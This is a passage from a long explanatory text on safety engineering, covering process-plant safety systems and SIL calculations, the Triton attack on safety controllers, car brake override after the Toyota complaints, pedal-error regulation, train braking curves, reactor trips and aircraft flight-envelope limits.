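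The IEC also requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works the valves without going through the logic solver. Designers may leave it out only if the plant's safety specification allows it. Operators can use the button to shut the feed valve even if the logic solver has crashed.

The whole chain has to act quickly enough. By 16 bar, the hot mixture is reacting fast, and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar per second. If the sensor takes one second, the logic solver half a second and the valves 8.5 seconds, the pressure reaches:

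16 + 0.1 × 10 = 17 bar

The remaining margin of 3 bar is for the pressure rise from the heat still to come from the liquid already in the reactor. A sticky feed valve that took 40 seconds to close would use up the entire margin, even though it did eventually close.

### What the safety system may not share

IEC 61508 is the IEC's general standard for safety systems built from electronics and software. IEC 61511 applies it to the process industry, and its second edition is IEC's *Functional safety* (2016). Both are based on the idea that whatever disturbs the process should not also disable the system that protects it.

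The 2003 edition requires the control system to be separate from the safety system, unless the plant builds the control system to the safety standard as well. The two may exchange information as long as this cannot stop the safety system from working. The edition is stricter about shared hardware, which plants most often want for sensors and valves. If a device's failure would upset the control system and so create a demand on the safety system, the safety function may not use that device unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

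If the control system and the safety system share a sensor, a single fault can both create a hazard and keep the safety system from responding to it. Suppose both systems read a reactor's pressure from the same sensor, and it sticks at 9 bar. The control system responds to the low reading by adding more feed. The real pressure rises, but the safety system does nothing because it also reads 9 bar.

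Designers also have to look for less obvious connections between layers. IEC asks whether material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. Using different brands of sensor would not help if the same material blocked the pipes leading to all of them.

IEC limits how much protection a plant's operator can claim from the control system, because that system may itself have caused the problem. The *risk reduction factor* measures this protection. A layer with a factor of 10 fails one time in ten when it is needed, so it cuts the risk to a tenth. The operator must claim a factor below 10 for an ordinary control system. The operator also may not assume that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record.

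The current edition keeps the ceiling of 10, according to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy. That edition also allows at most two items in the control system to count in one accident scenario. Kenexis warns that a "hot standby", a second control computer ready to take over, does not count as redundancy. The standby keeps the plant running when the first computer breaks down, but if both run the same faulty program, the second will have the same fault.

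### Safety integrity levels

IEC grades safety functions by how likely they are to fail when needed. The grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), run from 1 to 4:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
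| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 begins at the highest reliability an ordinary control system can claim, so such a system cannot claim any SIL. IEC tells process plants to avoid relying on a SIL 4 function where they reasonably can, because such reliability is hard to achieve and maintain. It tells them to consider making the process itself safer or adding another layer of protection instead.

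A safety valve may sit open for a year, and nobody will notice if it has rusted in place. Staff look for hidden faults with a *proof test*, in which they make the system act and check the result. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of *λ* per hour and staff test every *T* hours, the formula for the backup autopilot disconnect applies here too:

*average failure probability ≈ λT / 2*

With one fault per million hours and a yearly test, this gives:

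10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

The function would fail on about one demand in 230, which is within SIL 2. Testing it every three years instead would raise that to about one in 77, which is only SIL 1.

The fault rate has to cover the whole chain, because any one part can stop the chain from working. In the reactor, the sensor might contribute 0.3 faults per million hours, the logic solver 0.1 and the valves 0.6. A perfect logic solver would then improve the total by only a tenth, and more frequent valve tests would help much more.

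The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test shows that the feed valve moves but not that it shuts tightly, and so misses one fault in ten. Those faults stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after, say, 20 years:

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 175,200 / 2 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²

The function drops to SIL 1. The faults that the test misses are only a tenth of the total, but they contribute more than twice as much to the result as the faults it catches.

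The formula also omits design mistakes. If an engineer sets the trip point at 61 bar instead of 16, the system will fail on every demand, however reliable its parts are. The IEC acknowledges that many such causes of failure can only be judged qualitatively, so a safety integrity level on a certificate is weaker evidence than its numerical failure target suggests.

### Multiplying the layers

If layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is the product of their separate chances. In the reactor, suppose the control system fails once in 100,000 hours, which is 0.088 times a year. Suppose too that operators miss one alarm in ten, the safety system fails on 4.4 demands in 1,000 and the relief valve fails on one in 100. The reactor then exceeds its safe pressure this often:

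0.088 × 0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.01 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year

That is about once in 2.6 million years. But in most plants the alarm comes from the control system, which in this scenario has just failed. If the alarm fails along with it, the operators get no warning, and their factor of ten no longer applies.

Now let the safety system share the control system's pressure sensor to save money. The sensor sticks at a low reading 0.3 times per million hours, or 0.0026 times a year. When it does, it causes the demand and blinds the safety system, which leaves only the relief valve:

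0.0026 × 0.01 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year

| Arrangement | Reactor exceeds its safe pressure |
|---|---|
| All layers independent | once in 2.6 million years |
| Alarm fails with the control system | once in 260,000 years |
| Alarm fails and the sensor is shared | once in 33,000 years |

The sensor causes only 3% of the control system's failures, yet sharing it makes the accident eight times as likely. As with the angle-of-attack vanes, the shared fault is a more likely cause of the accident than all the combinations of separate faults that happen to coincide. Very long intervals like the one in the first row should therefore raise suspicion, because someone may have multiplied the failure probabilities of layers that share a part.

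### The Triton attack

These calculations assume that parts fail by chance. In August 2017, a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down because someone had tried to reprogram its safety system. Investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, on a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric.

The controllers have a physical key on the front panel that protects the program from changes in the "run" position and allows them in the "program" position. Someone had left it in "program". When the attackers tried to install their own code, it failed the controllers' check and the controllers went to their safe state, which shut down the plant, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), from the US military's technical archive.

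The security company Dragos concluded in an early analysis, *TRISIS Malware* (2017), that Triton exploited no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. In January 2018, however, Schneider disclosed that the malware had used a previously unknown flaw in older versions of the controllers' built-in software, or firmware, to gain more extensive access. The attackers first had to reach the safety system from outside. Andrew Kling of Schneider said in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* that the plant had connected the safety system to a network zone at the level of the company's business systems. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* describes a different route, through a control system that the plant had partly integrated with the safety system.

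Schneider had an obvious interest in blaming its customer's setup, but Dragos also found that the key was in the "program" position and that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Whichever route the attackers took, the plant had given up the separation its safety system depended on.

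An attacker with access to both systems could disable the protection and then cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The figure of 4.4 failures per 1,000 demands does not apply to that case, because it assumes that failures and demands coincide only by chance. A yearly test would also help little if the attacker struck between tests. The key would have been a better defense, since software cannot turn it. Hackers also cannot tamper with a spring-loaded relief valve through software, which is a good reason to keep one even where the safety computer is very reliable.

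The controllers' self-check worked, and the plant was unharmed. But the attackers had made a mistake in their code, and a more careful attack might have left the controllers running normally until they were needed. Schneider advised customers to isolate their safety networks and remove the key when nobody is programming. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in the "program" position.

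According to a press article republished by InfoSec News, the same malware had already shut down the plant in June 2017. Staff blamed that shutdown on a mechanical glitch, and the owners called in investigators only after the second shutdown, in August.

### The price of false alarms

The staff's explanation in June seemed reasonable, because safety systems do sometimes shut down a plant when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious or nuisance trip. Fail-safe designs make these trips more common, since any broken wire or leak in the air supply closes a valve.

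A false trip interrupts production and forces a shutdown and restart, which have their own hazards. If trips happen often, staff stop believing them and may be tempted to bypass the system. The IEC therefore requires designers to state the highest rate of false trips they will accept, alongside the level of protection they need.

The trip point involves the same trade-off. Lowering it from 16 bar to 12 would give the reactor more time to cool before the relief valve opened. But if the pressure normally swings between 9 and 12 bar, the plant would trip when nothing was wrong. It would also trip before the alarm at 13 bar, so the operators would never have a chance to fix the problem themselves.

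Extra sensors can reduce dangerous failures, false trips or both, depending on how many must agree before the plant shuts down. Suppose each sensor has one hidden dangerous fault per million hours, gets a yearly test and causes a false trip once in 20 years:

| Plant trips when | Chance of missing a demand | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor signals | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | once in 20 years |
| Either of two sensors signals | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | once in 10 years |
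| Both of two sensors signal | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | very rare |
| Any two of three sensors signal | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | very rare |

If either of two sensors can trip the plant, both must fail before it misses a demand (a condition that requires a trip), but there are twice as many sources of false trips as with one sensor. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false trips but doubles a single sensor's chance of missing a demand. Requiring any two of three sensors to agree keeps both false trips and missed demands low. This arrangement would miss demands three times as often as the either-of-two arrangement if sensors failed independently, but when one fault in ten affects all the sensors at once, both miss about 4.4 demands in 10,000. Two-of-three voting still has far fewer false trips.

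A spare sensor also lets the plant keep running when the safety system detects a fault in itself. IEC rules allow this while technicians repair the faulty part, provided they finish within the time assumed in the reliability calculation. If they take longer, the plant must go to a safe state. A plant with no spare must either shut down or use other measures during the repair that reduce the risk by at least as much as the working safety system did.

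## Brake override in cars after the Toyota complaints

The brake pedal is the closest thing a car has to an emergency stop, but on many older cars it had no priority over the accelerator. If something held the accelerator down, the engine kept driving the car forward against the brakes, and stopping depended on how hard and how steadily the driver pressed the brake pedal.

### The Lexus crash and the recalls

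On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES350 traveling at very high speed failed to stop at the end of a highway near San Diego, California, and four people died. The driver, who had the car on loan, had been a California Highway Patrol officer for 19 years.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reports the investigators' findings in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012). Floor mats were stacked in the driver's footwell, and the evidence suggested that they had trapped the accelerator pedal. An earlier customer had reported the same car speeding out of control at more than 80 mph. Heat had destroyed some of the brake components, so the driver must have been braking for a long time. The investigators could not tell whether anyone had tried shifting to neutral or switching off the engine, which used a push button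 instead of a key.

Other drivers had complained to NHTSA of similar incidents. One driver reached 80 mph with a stuck accelerator and, even by riding the brakes, could slow only to 60. The driver eventually found a place to pull off and shifted into neutral. The dealer blamed a rubber mat lying on top of the standard one.

Toyota issued a recall over floor mats in late 2009. A second recall in early 2010 covered pedals that could stick after the driver released them, according to HuffPost. The two problems affected nearly 8 million vehicles, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA study clears Toyota of automobile defects*. Toyota recalled another 2.17 million vehicles in February 2011, and NHTSA fined the company $50 million for acting too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auto safety regulator scraps its proposal to prevent unintended acceleration*.

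### The search for an electronic cause

Floor mats and sticky pedals are mechanical problems, but the cars also had electronic throttle control. In this system, sensors measure the position of the accelerator pedal, and a computer sets how far to open the throttle, the flap that lets air into the engine. Older cars connected the pedal to the throttle with a cable. In the electronic system, a bad sensor or a software error might open the throttle when nobody was touching the pedal. In March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to look for such a fault.

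Michael Kirsch, who led NASA's ten-month investigation, said in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement that NASA "found no evidence" of an electronic cause of large unintended throttle openings. The Los Angeles Times later wrote that the investigations had "ruled out" electronic defects in high-speed crashes, which is a stronger claim. Finding no evidence of a fault makes one less likely, but cannot exclude it in a system this complicated. NHTSA concluded that, besides cases of trapped and sticking pedals, some drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

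Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a safety advocacy group, objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to check how the two agencies reached their conclusions. The group also said that NASA's team had found tin whiskers in every accelerator pedal it examined that had one type of sensor. Tin whiskers are hair-thin crystals that grow from tin solder and can cause short circuits. Their presence shows that the pedals could develop electrical faults, but not that such a fault ever opened a throttle wide, since electronic throttles generally have duplicate signals and checks to catch bad readings.

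*Bookout v. Toyota* was an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal Camry crash. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, told the jury that corrupted memory could stop one of the tasks, or subprograms, that the engine computer runs side by side. He said this task controlled the throttle and also ran several of the checks meant to catch throttle faults, so if it stopped, the throttle could stay open undetected.

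Toyota denied that its software was at fault and blamed driver error. The jury found for the plaintiffs, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Barr's testimony and NASA's result are compatible, because Barr described a way the software could fail, while NASA looked for a cause of the reported incidents and did not find an electronic one. A civil verdict also requires only that an explanation be more likely than not, and this kind of software failure may leave no trace in the wreck.

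### Brakes against the engine

Some commenters on NHTSA's later proposal argued that cars need no special override because a driver who presses the brake hard enough can always overpower the engine. An example with made-up round numbers shows why this is usually true and why people still crash.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car is traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph). Its engine at full throttle pushes it forward with 4,000 newtons, and its brakes can hold it back with 12,000. Ignoring air resistance and treating both forces as constant, the deceleration under full braking is:

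accelerator released: 12,000 / 1,500 = 8 m/s²

accelerator stuck: (12,000 − 4,000) / 1,500 ≈ 5.3 m/s²

Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so it rises from 56 meters to 84, an increase of 50%. NHTSA measured increases of about 35 to 70% in test cars without an override.

The brakes therefore meet the condition that a person's controls must be stronger than whatever they counter. But drivers rarely brake at full force. In everyday driving, they might use 3,000 newtons, which is less than the engine is producing. If they brake this lightly, the car keeps accelerating, and they may well conclude that the brakes have failed. Many people who complained to NHTSA thought so, including some who managed to stop.

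Riding the brakes makes matters worse because hot brakes grip less. Holding this car at a steady 30 m/s against the engine turns 4,000 × 30 = 120,000 joules into heat every second, while one full stop from that speed produces 675,000 joules. After a minute, the brakes have absorbed as much heat as in more than ten full stops.

Drivers can also lose the power assist. In most cars with gasoline engines, a booster uses the partial vacuum in the engine's intake to multiply the force of the driver's foot. The vacuum forms because the engine draws air past a mostly closed throttle. With the throttle wide open, little vacuum remains, so the booster relies on what it has stored. Each press of the brake pedal uses some of that, so a driver who pumps the brakes can exhaust it quickly.

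Suppose each newton on the pedal produces 40 newtons of braking with the assist and 10 without it:

| What the driver is trying to do | Braking force | Pedal force with assist | Pedal force without assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gently, accelerator released | 3,000 N | 75 N (17 lb) | 300 N (67 lb) |
| Hold a steady speed, accelerator stuck | 4,000 N | 100 N (22 lb) | 400 N (90 lb) |
| Slow gently, accelerator stuck | 7,000 N | 175 N (39 lb) | 700 N (157 lb) |
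| Brake at full force | 12,000 N | 300 N (67 lb) | 1,200 N (270 lb) |

A driver who has used up the vacuum by pumping the brake pedal has to press more than nine times as hard as usual just to slow gently. Pressing hard once and holding may never take more than 300 newtons. A frightened driver at 80 mph may not think of this simple and correct response, because it is natural to pump the pedal when the brakes seem not to work.

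### How brake-throttle override works

Brake-throttle override keeps the engine or motor from working against the brakes. The engine computer continuously checks both pedals. If the driver brakes while the accelerator is still down, the computer ignores or reduces the accelerator command. Depending on the car, it may close the throttle, cut the fuel or reduce the current to an electric motor. Closing the throttle can also restore the vacuum that the brake booster uses.

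The software responds the same way whether the accelerator is trapped, sticking, or pressed by a driver who is braking with the left foot, unless the carmaker adds conditions. Some systems wait about a second before acting, because drivers often overlap the pedals briefly and a car can't gain much speed in that time. Others also check the car's speed, the engine's speed, how far the brake pedal has moved, or which pedal was pressed first.

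These conditions exist because people sometimes press both pedals on purpose. A driver positioning a trailer may hold the car on the brake while adding a little power, and police officers sometimes push a stalled car out of traffic. Both happen at low speed. Pressing the brake before the accelerator also suggests a deliberate maneuver, whereas a trapped accelerator is already down when the driver reaches for the brake. Pedal order is a neater way to judge intention than the force thresholds used for steering overrides, though a system that relied on order alone could make errors when a driver releases the brake and presses it again.

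In NHTSA's tests at up to 99 mph, cars with an override typically needed less than 5% more distance to stop with the accelerator held to the floor than with it released, and never more than 15%. A short delay before the override cuts the power accounts for an increase of that size. With a half-second delay, the example car needs 61 meters to stop instead of 56, or about 8% more.

### The 2012 proposal

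In April 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring the override on new cars, light trucks and buses with electronic throttles, up to a loaded weight of 10,000 pounds. The proposal included a stopping-distance test and a requirement that the electronics reduce engine power whenever the pedals conflicted. The second requirement was needed because a car with strong brakes and a weak engine could pass the test without any override, and its driver would still have to brake against the engine's power.

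In the stopping test, a driver would hold the accelerator at least a quarter of the way down and brake from a speed between 19 and 99 mph. The car's stopping distance could be at most 5% longer than the existing brake standard allows with the accelerator released. As in that standard, the car would get six attempts and need to pass only one.

Carmakers could leave the override inactive below 10 mph to allow for work with trailers and similar tasks. If the car then sped up past 10 mph with the pedals still in conflict, the override would have to act. Once active, it would have to stay on until the car had stopped and the conflict had ended. NHTSA did not propose to ban an off switch, but thought the override should come back on whenever the driver restarted the car.

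The agency could not estimate how many lives the rule would save, because its crash databases contained only a handful of reports of stuck accelerators, usually with no explanation beyond the driver's account. It expected the cost to be close to zero, though, since almost every 2012 model already had the feature.

### The withdrawal in 2019

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 14 May 2019. By then, every 2018 light vehicle on sale in the United States had an override, and the agency did not expect any manufacturer to remove it, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019). The agency also cited the difficulty of writing objective tests. Commenters had asked it to clarify details such as gear position and brake application, and many worried that drivers would no longer be able to use both pedals together deliberately. Drivers of manual cars pointed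 out that they sometimes press the brake and accelerator together when changing gear, and that they can disconnect the engine with the clutch.

Jason Levine, then head of the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety, told the Los Angeles Times that without a requirement there was "no performance standard" for the throttle control system and nothing to stop a carmaker from selling the override as a luxury feature. He added that it would take years to find out whether companies had installed it only because a rule was coming.

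Carmakers seem unlikely to remove brake override, since the software is cheap and a company without it would look careless after the next stuck pedal. It is more plausible that they would weaken it gradually. A manufacturer could lengthen the delay or add conditions to avoid annoying customers, and no federal stopping test would reveal the change. Existing systems performed well in NHTSA's tests, so a minimum standard would have preserved that performance at little cost.

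### When the engine computer itself fails

NASA called brake override a "broad defense" against unwanted engine power, whether the cause was electronic, software or mechanical. It does protect against many electronic faults. If a broken sensor signals that the accelerator is fully down, the computer still receives the brake signal and can cut the power.

But the override is part of the engine control system. If the program that reads the pedals has crashed, as in Barr's theory, an override that runs in the same program crashes with it. The driver then has to rely on the brakes alone. A chemical plant's safety system avoids this problem by having its own sensors and logic, and a car could use a separate computer to compare the pedals and cut the power.

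The other half of NHTSA's proposal, on electronic faults, would have required the engine to return to idle, or near it, after a wire in the throttle system broke, came loose or shorted. It excluded failures inside the control computer, which NHTSA compared to the internal parts of a carburetor, so it would not have addressed the most serious allegation against Toyota's software. The agency withdrew this half too, acknowledging that it didn't know whether loose connections were an appreciable risk in electronic systems. It pointed instead to ISO 26262, a voluntary standard on designing safe vehicle electronics, but said that turning such a standard into performance requirements would be difficult.

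### Devices for the wrong pedal

Brake override also does nothing for a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake and never touches the brake, because it acts only when both pedals are pressed. This may be the more common problem. NHTSA found 9,701 complaints of unintended acceleration between January 2000 and March 2010. Of those that gave a starting speed, 2,039 involved a crash, and in 84% of these the car was going slower than 15 mph when the acceleration began. Such speeds are more typical of parking than of a mat trapping the pedal on a highway. But because people choose whether to complain, the complaints are not a reliable sample of all crashes.

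A pedal-error device handles such cases by overruling the driver. If its sensors detect an obstacle close to the car and the driver suddenly floors the accelerator, the device limits the acceleration. Japan proposed an international rule for these devices because its older drivers are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. In British crash data, seven out of eight such errors involved cars with automatic transmission, so the rule covers only vehicles without a clutch pedal.

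The resulting UN Regulation No. 175 took effect on 23 June 2025. The United Nations (2024) lists 59 parties that apply it, including Japan and the European Union but not the United States. Applying the regulation does not by itself oblige a country to require the device in new cars.

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, summarizes the tests in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026). The car stands 1 or 1.5 meters from another vehicle, a wall or a pedestrian target, and the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h (5 mph) and at least 30% slower than it would have been going with no obstacle there.

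Suppose a car normally accelerates at 5 m/s². After 1 meter it would be going:

√(2 × 5 × 1) ≈ 3.2 m/s, or 11.4 km/h

A 30% cut brings this down to 8 km/h, just within the limit. From 1.5 meters the car would reach 13.9 km/h, and a 30% cut would leave it at 9.8, so the device has to cut the speed by more than that. A 30% cut in speed removes about half the energy of an impact, because the energy depends on the square of the speed, but a pedestrian could still get hurt.

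The original regulation tested only cars starting from rest, against vehicles and walls. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added pedestrians, light trucks and cars already creeping forward with no foot on the accelerator. A creeping car can hit the obstacle at any speed and still pass, as long as the device has begun to limit the acceleration by the time of impact. None of these tests covers a driver who floors the accelerator by mistake on an open road.

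The device must give the driver a visual warning. If the driver can switch the device off, the car must show when it is off, and the regulation sets conditions for turning it back on. A driver may need to accelerate toward something the sensors have mistaken for an obstacle. Brake override does not have this problem because it acts only when the driver is braking.

Japan will require devices that prevent pedal misoperation on new domestic models from September 2028 and on imported ones a year later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*. Stricter tests will apply to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. Most recent Japanese-made vehicles already had such a device when the government announced its plan, according to VOI, citing the Kyodo news agency. NHTSA dropped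 its brake override rule partly because most carmakers had already adopted the technology. Japan went ahead despite similar adoption, so it will have a minimum standard if carmakers later cut costs.

Requirements for new models do little for people who keep older cars. South Korea has proposed its own mandate for passenger cars from January 2029, and it has also begun to certify devices that owners can add to cars already on the road. The certification standards took effect on 27 August 2026, according to Financial News' *Certification Standards for Pedal Misapplication Prevention Devices Take Effect on August 27* (2026).

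## When automation should win over the person

A pedal-error device reverses the usual rule that the person wins, since it holds the car back while the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. Trains, reactors and some aircraft have similar systems. One argument for them is that a right to intervene is useless when a danger develops faster than anyone can react. The person may also be unconscious, confused or mistaken, and letting them veto the system can then turn a near miss into an accident. Some protective actions also do little harm when they are unnecessary. Stopping a train without cause, for example, usually only delays it. But few such actions are completely harmless. Perez points out that even stopping an escalator without cause can injure the people riding it.

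MCAS also pushed against pilots for the sake of safety, so that purpose alone does not justify giving automation this power. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter design, in which a filter sits between the machine and its controller, whether a person or a computer. The filter changes a command only if it would make the machine unsafe, and then as little as possible.

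"Unsafe" has a precise meaning here. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the machine can still avoid the accident with the brakes or controls it has. For a train at speed *v*, with braking deceleration *a* and distance *d* to the point where it must stop, this means:

*v*² / 2*a* ≤ *d*

The filter has to act before the two sides become equal, which on a fast train happens kilometers before any collision.

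### The braking curve

On 25 April 2005 a commuter train in Amagasaki, Japan, entered a curve at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70 km/h. It derailed and hit an apartment building, killing 106 passengers and the driver. The driver had overrun the previous station and was probably listening to a radio conversation about it instead of braking. The line had equipment that reacted to stop signals, but nothing at the curve checked the train's speed.

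The sideways force on a train grows with the square of its speed, so at 116 km/h it was about 2.7 times what it would have been at the 70 km/h limit. Braking from 116 km/h to 70 at a moderate 0.8 m/s² takes 16 seconds and a little over 400 meters. A simple computer could have applied the train's brakes, which were working.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) does this continuously, for stopping points as well as speed limits. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the calculation:

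1. Equipment along the track tells the train where it must next stop or slow down, and how steep the track is on the way.
2. The onboard computer measures the train's position, speed and acceleration. It allows for the possibility that the train is going faster than the sensors indicate.
3. Working backward from the target, it finds the highest speed at each point from which the emergency brake could still stop the train in time. This is the braking curve.
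4. It adds the distance the train covers while the brakes build up to full force. The result is the point at which the computer will "bypass the human in charge" and brake.
5. It then calculates earlier points at which to alert the driver.

In the agency's example, a high-speed train is running downhill at 300 km/h. The driver gets the first indication 7,513 meters before the stopping point and has nine seconds to start braking before the permitted speed begins to fall. If the driver does nothing, the display becomes more prominent, a warning sounds, and the driver has another four seconds to act. If the driver still doesn't brake, the computer applies the emergency brake about 6,430 meters before the stopping point.

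Much of that distance is margin. The computer multiplies the train's nominal braking by roughly 0.8, so that the chance of the brakes doing worse on dry rails is one in a billion, and by another 0.893 for wet rails. If the nominal deceleration were 1 m/s² (an invented figure) and the slope took away 0.1, the computer would count on:

1 × 0.8 × 0.893 − 0.1 ≈ 0.61 m/s²

At 300 km/h, the safety margin increases the braking distance from 3.5 km to about 5.7 km, so trains must run further apart and the line can carry fewer of them. Needless emergency braking can also damage the train and the track, so some versions of ETCS apply the ordinary brake first.

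The driver can brake earlier than the computer at any time, but cannot make it brake later.

### Passing a stopping point

Sometimes a train has to pass a point where ETCS would stop it, for example because of a signaling fault. The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, part of the drivers' handbook, sets out the procedure. The driver needs a formal order from the signaller, who controls traffic on the line, and then checks the speed limit and selects the override on the cab display. The driver can select it only at or below a speed that each country sets. The override ends when the train has passed the point or after a set time or distance, whichever comes first.

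In Germany, the speed is 40 km/h on lines where ETCS works by radio and 20 km/h on lines with a simpler version, according to the track operator DB Netz (2022). The override ends after 400 meters or 255 seconds, whichever comes first. A train at 40 km/h covers 400 meters in 36 seconds, so the time limit matters only if the train averages less than about 6 km/h.

Beyond the stopping point, the driver must go slowly enough to stop within the track they can see is clear. According to the European Railway Agency's *Staff responsible (SR)*, the computer still enforces a speed limit and brakes if the train goes beyond a set distance. But Germany sets that distance to infinity, and a driver who has stopped the train can change both values. Enabling the override button also doesn't require the signaller's order, so a driver could apparently press it without getting one.

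The low speed provides most of the protection. At 40 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² stops in less than 90 meters, a distance the driver can usually see. At 300 km/h, the driver would need to see several kilometers ahead. ETCS therefore returns control to the driver only where human eyesight and reactions are good enough.

### Reactor trips

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. The rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The magnets get their power through two circuit breakers in series, so if either one opens, the rods fall and the chain reaction stops within seconds. The fuel still needs cooling because it keeps giving off heat, though far less than before.

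Sensors measure the reactor's power, pressure, temperature and water levels. If enough sensors show that a value has passed its limit, the protection system opens the breakers. Operators can also open the breakers with a switch in the control room. US regulations require both methods by incorporating IEEE 603, an engineering standard for nuclear safety systems.

Under the same standard, a protective action must run to completion, whether a person or the automatic system started it. Only a deliberate action by an operator may then return the system to normal. Without this rule, the system could leave a valve half closed or stop a cooling pump too soon if a reading dipped back below its limit.

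Operators can still intervene dangerously after an automatic safety action is complete. At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically while the reactor was losing water through a stuck valve. Operators misread a water-level gauge, concluded that the system was too full and cut back the flow. About half the core melted. Operators do eventually need to be able to stop such pumps, so a rule against ever touching them would not work.

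The opposite failure occurred at the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983. The water in a steam generator fell too low, and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators noticed and used the manual switch about half a minute later, and the rods fell. Investigators then discovered that the automatic trip had also failed three days earlier, unnoticed because an operator had used the switch at almost the same moment.

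The automatic signal cut the voltage to a small latch on each breaker, but both latches had stuck after poor maintenance. The manual switch cut that voltage too, but it also energized a second coil that could open the breaker without the latch. The operators succeeded partly because they were alert and partly because their switch did not depend on the latches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards required the automatic signal to operate the second coil as well.

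Salem is a good argument for letting operators start a shutdown, but it does not support letting them cancel one. Suppose the automatic trip fails on one real demand in 10,000, and operators miss one in ten of those failures. The reactor then goes without a needed trip once in 100,000 demands. If operators can also cancel trips, and they wrongly cancel one real trip in 100, the reactor goes without a needed trip about once in 100 demands, a thousand times as often. Avoiding some false trips does not justify that increase unless false trips are themselves very dangerous. Process plants similarly use safety valves that stay shut until someone resets them.

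### Flight limits pilots can and cannot exceed

Airliner manufacturers disagree about how far automation should restrict the pilot. On an Airbus with electronic flight controls, the sidestick sends the pilot's command to computers, which carry it out only within certain limits. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls all the way back gets at most 2.5 g, and the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall. These are hard limits, meaning the pilot cannot exceed them by applying more force to the stick.

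The Boeing 777 has soft limits. If the pilot banks it beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by turning the wheel harder.

Hard limits let a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to feel for the edge of the stall. They also helped in January 2009, when an Airbus A320 lost both engines after hitting geese and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The NTSB found that the stall protection had let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall, but that the software had also weakened his last nose-up inputs, so the nose did not rise as far as it could have.

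Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that a pilot may have good reason to risk damaging the aircraft. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific after an engine lost power, and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled roughly 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, while recovering, and landed the badly damaged aircraft with everyone alive. But Airbus-style protection might have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

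A hard limit on angle of attack is easier to defend than a hard limit on load. A pilot has almost nothing to gain by exceeding the stall angle, because the wing then produces less lift. Exceeding a 2.5 g load limit does tighten the pull-up, and US rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, or 3.75 g in this case.

Either kind of limit also depends on its sensors, as the frozen vanes on the A321 showed.

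### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out or lost track of which way is up. Air Force Magazine reports that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and pilots who got warnings too early learned to ignore them or switched them off.

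The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, flies the recovery itself. It carries a digital terrain map and continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the recovery approaches. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the system performs the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

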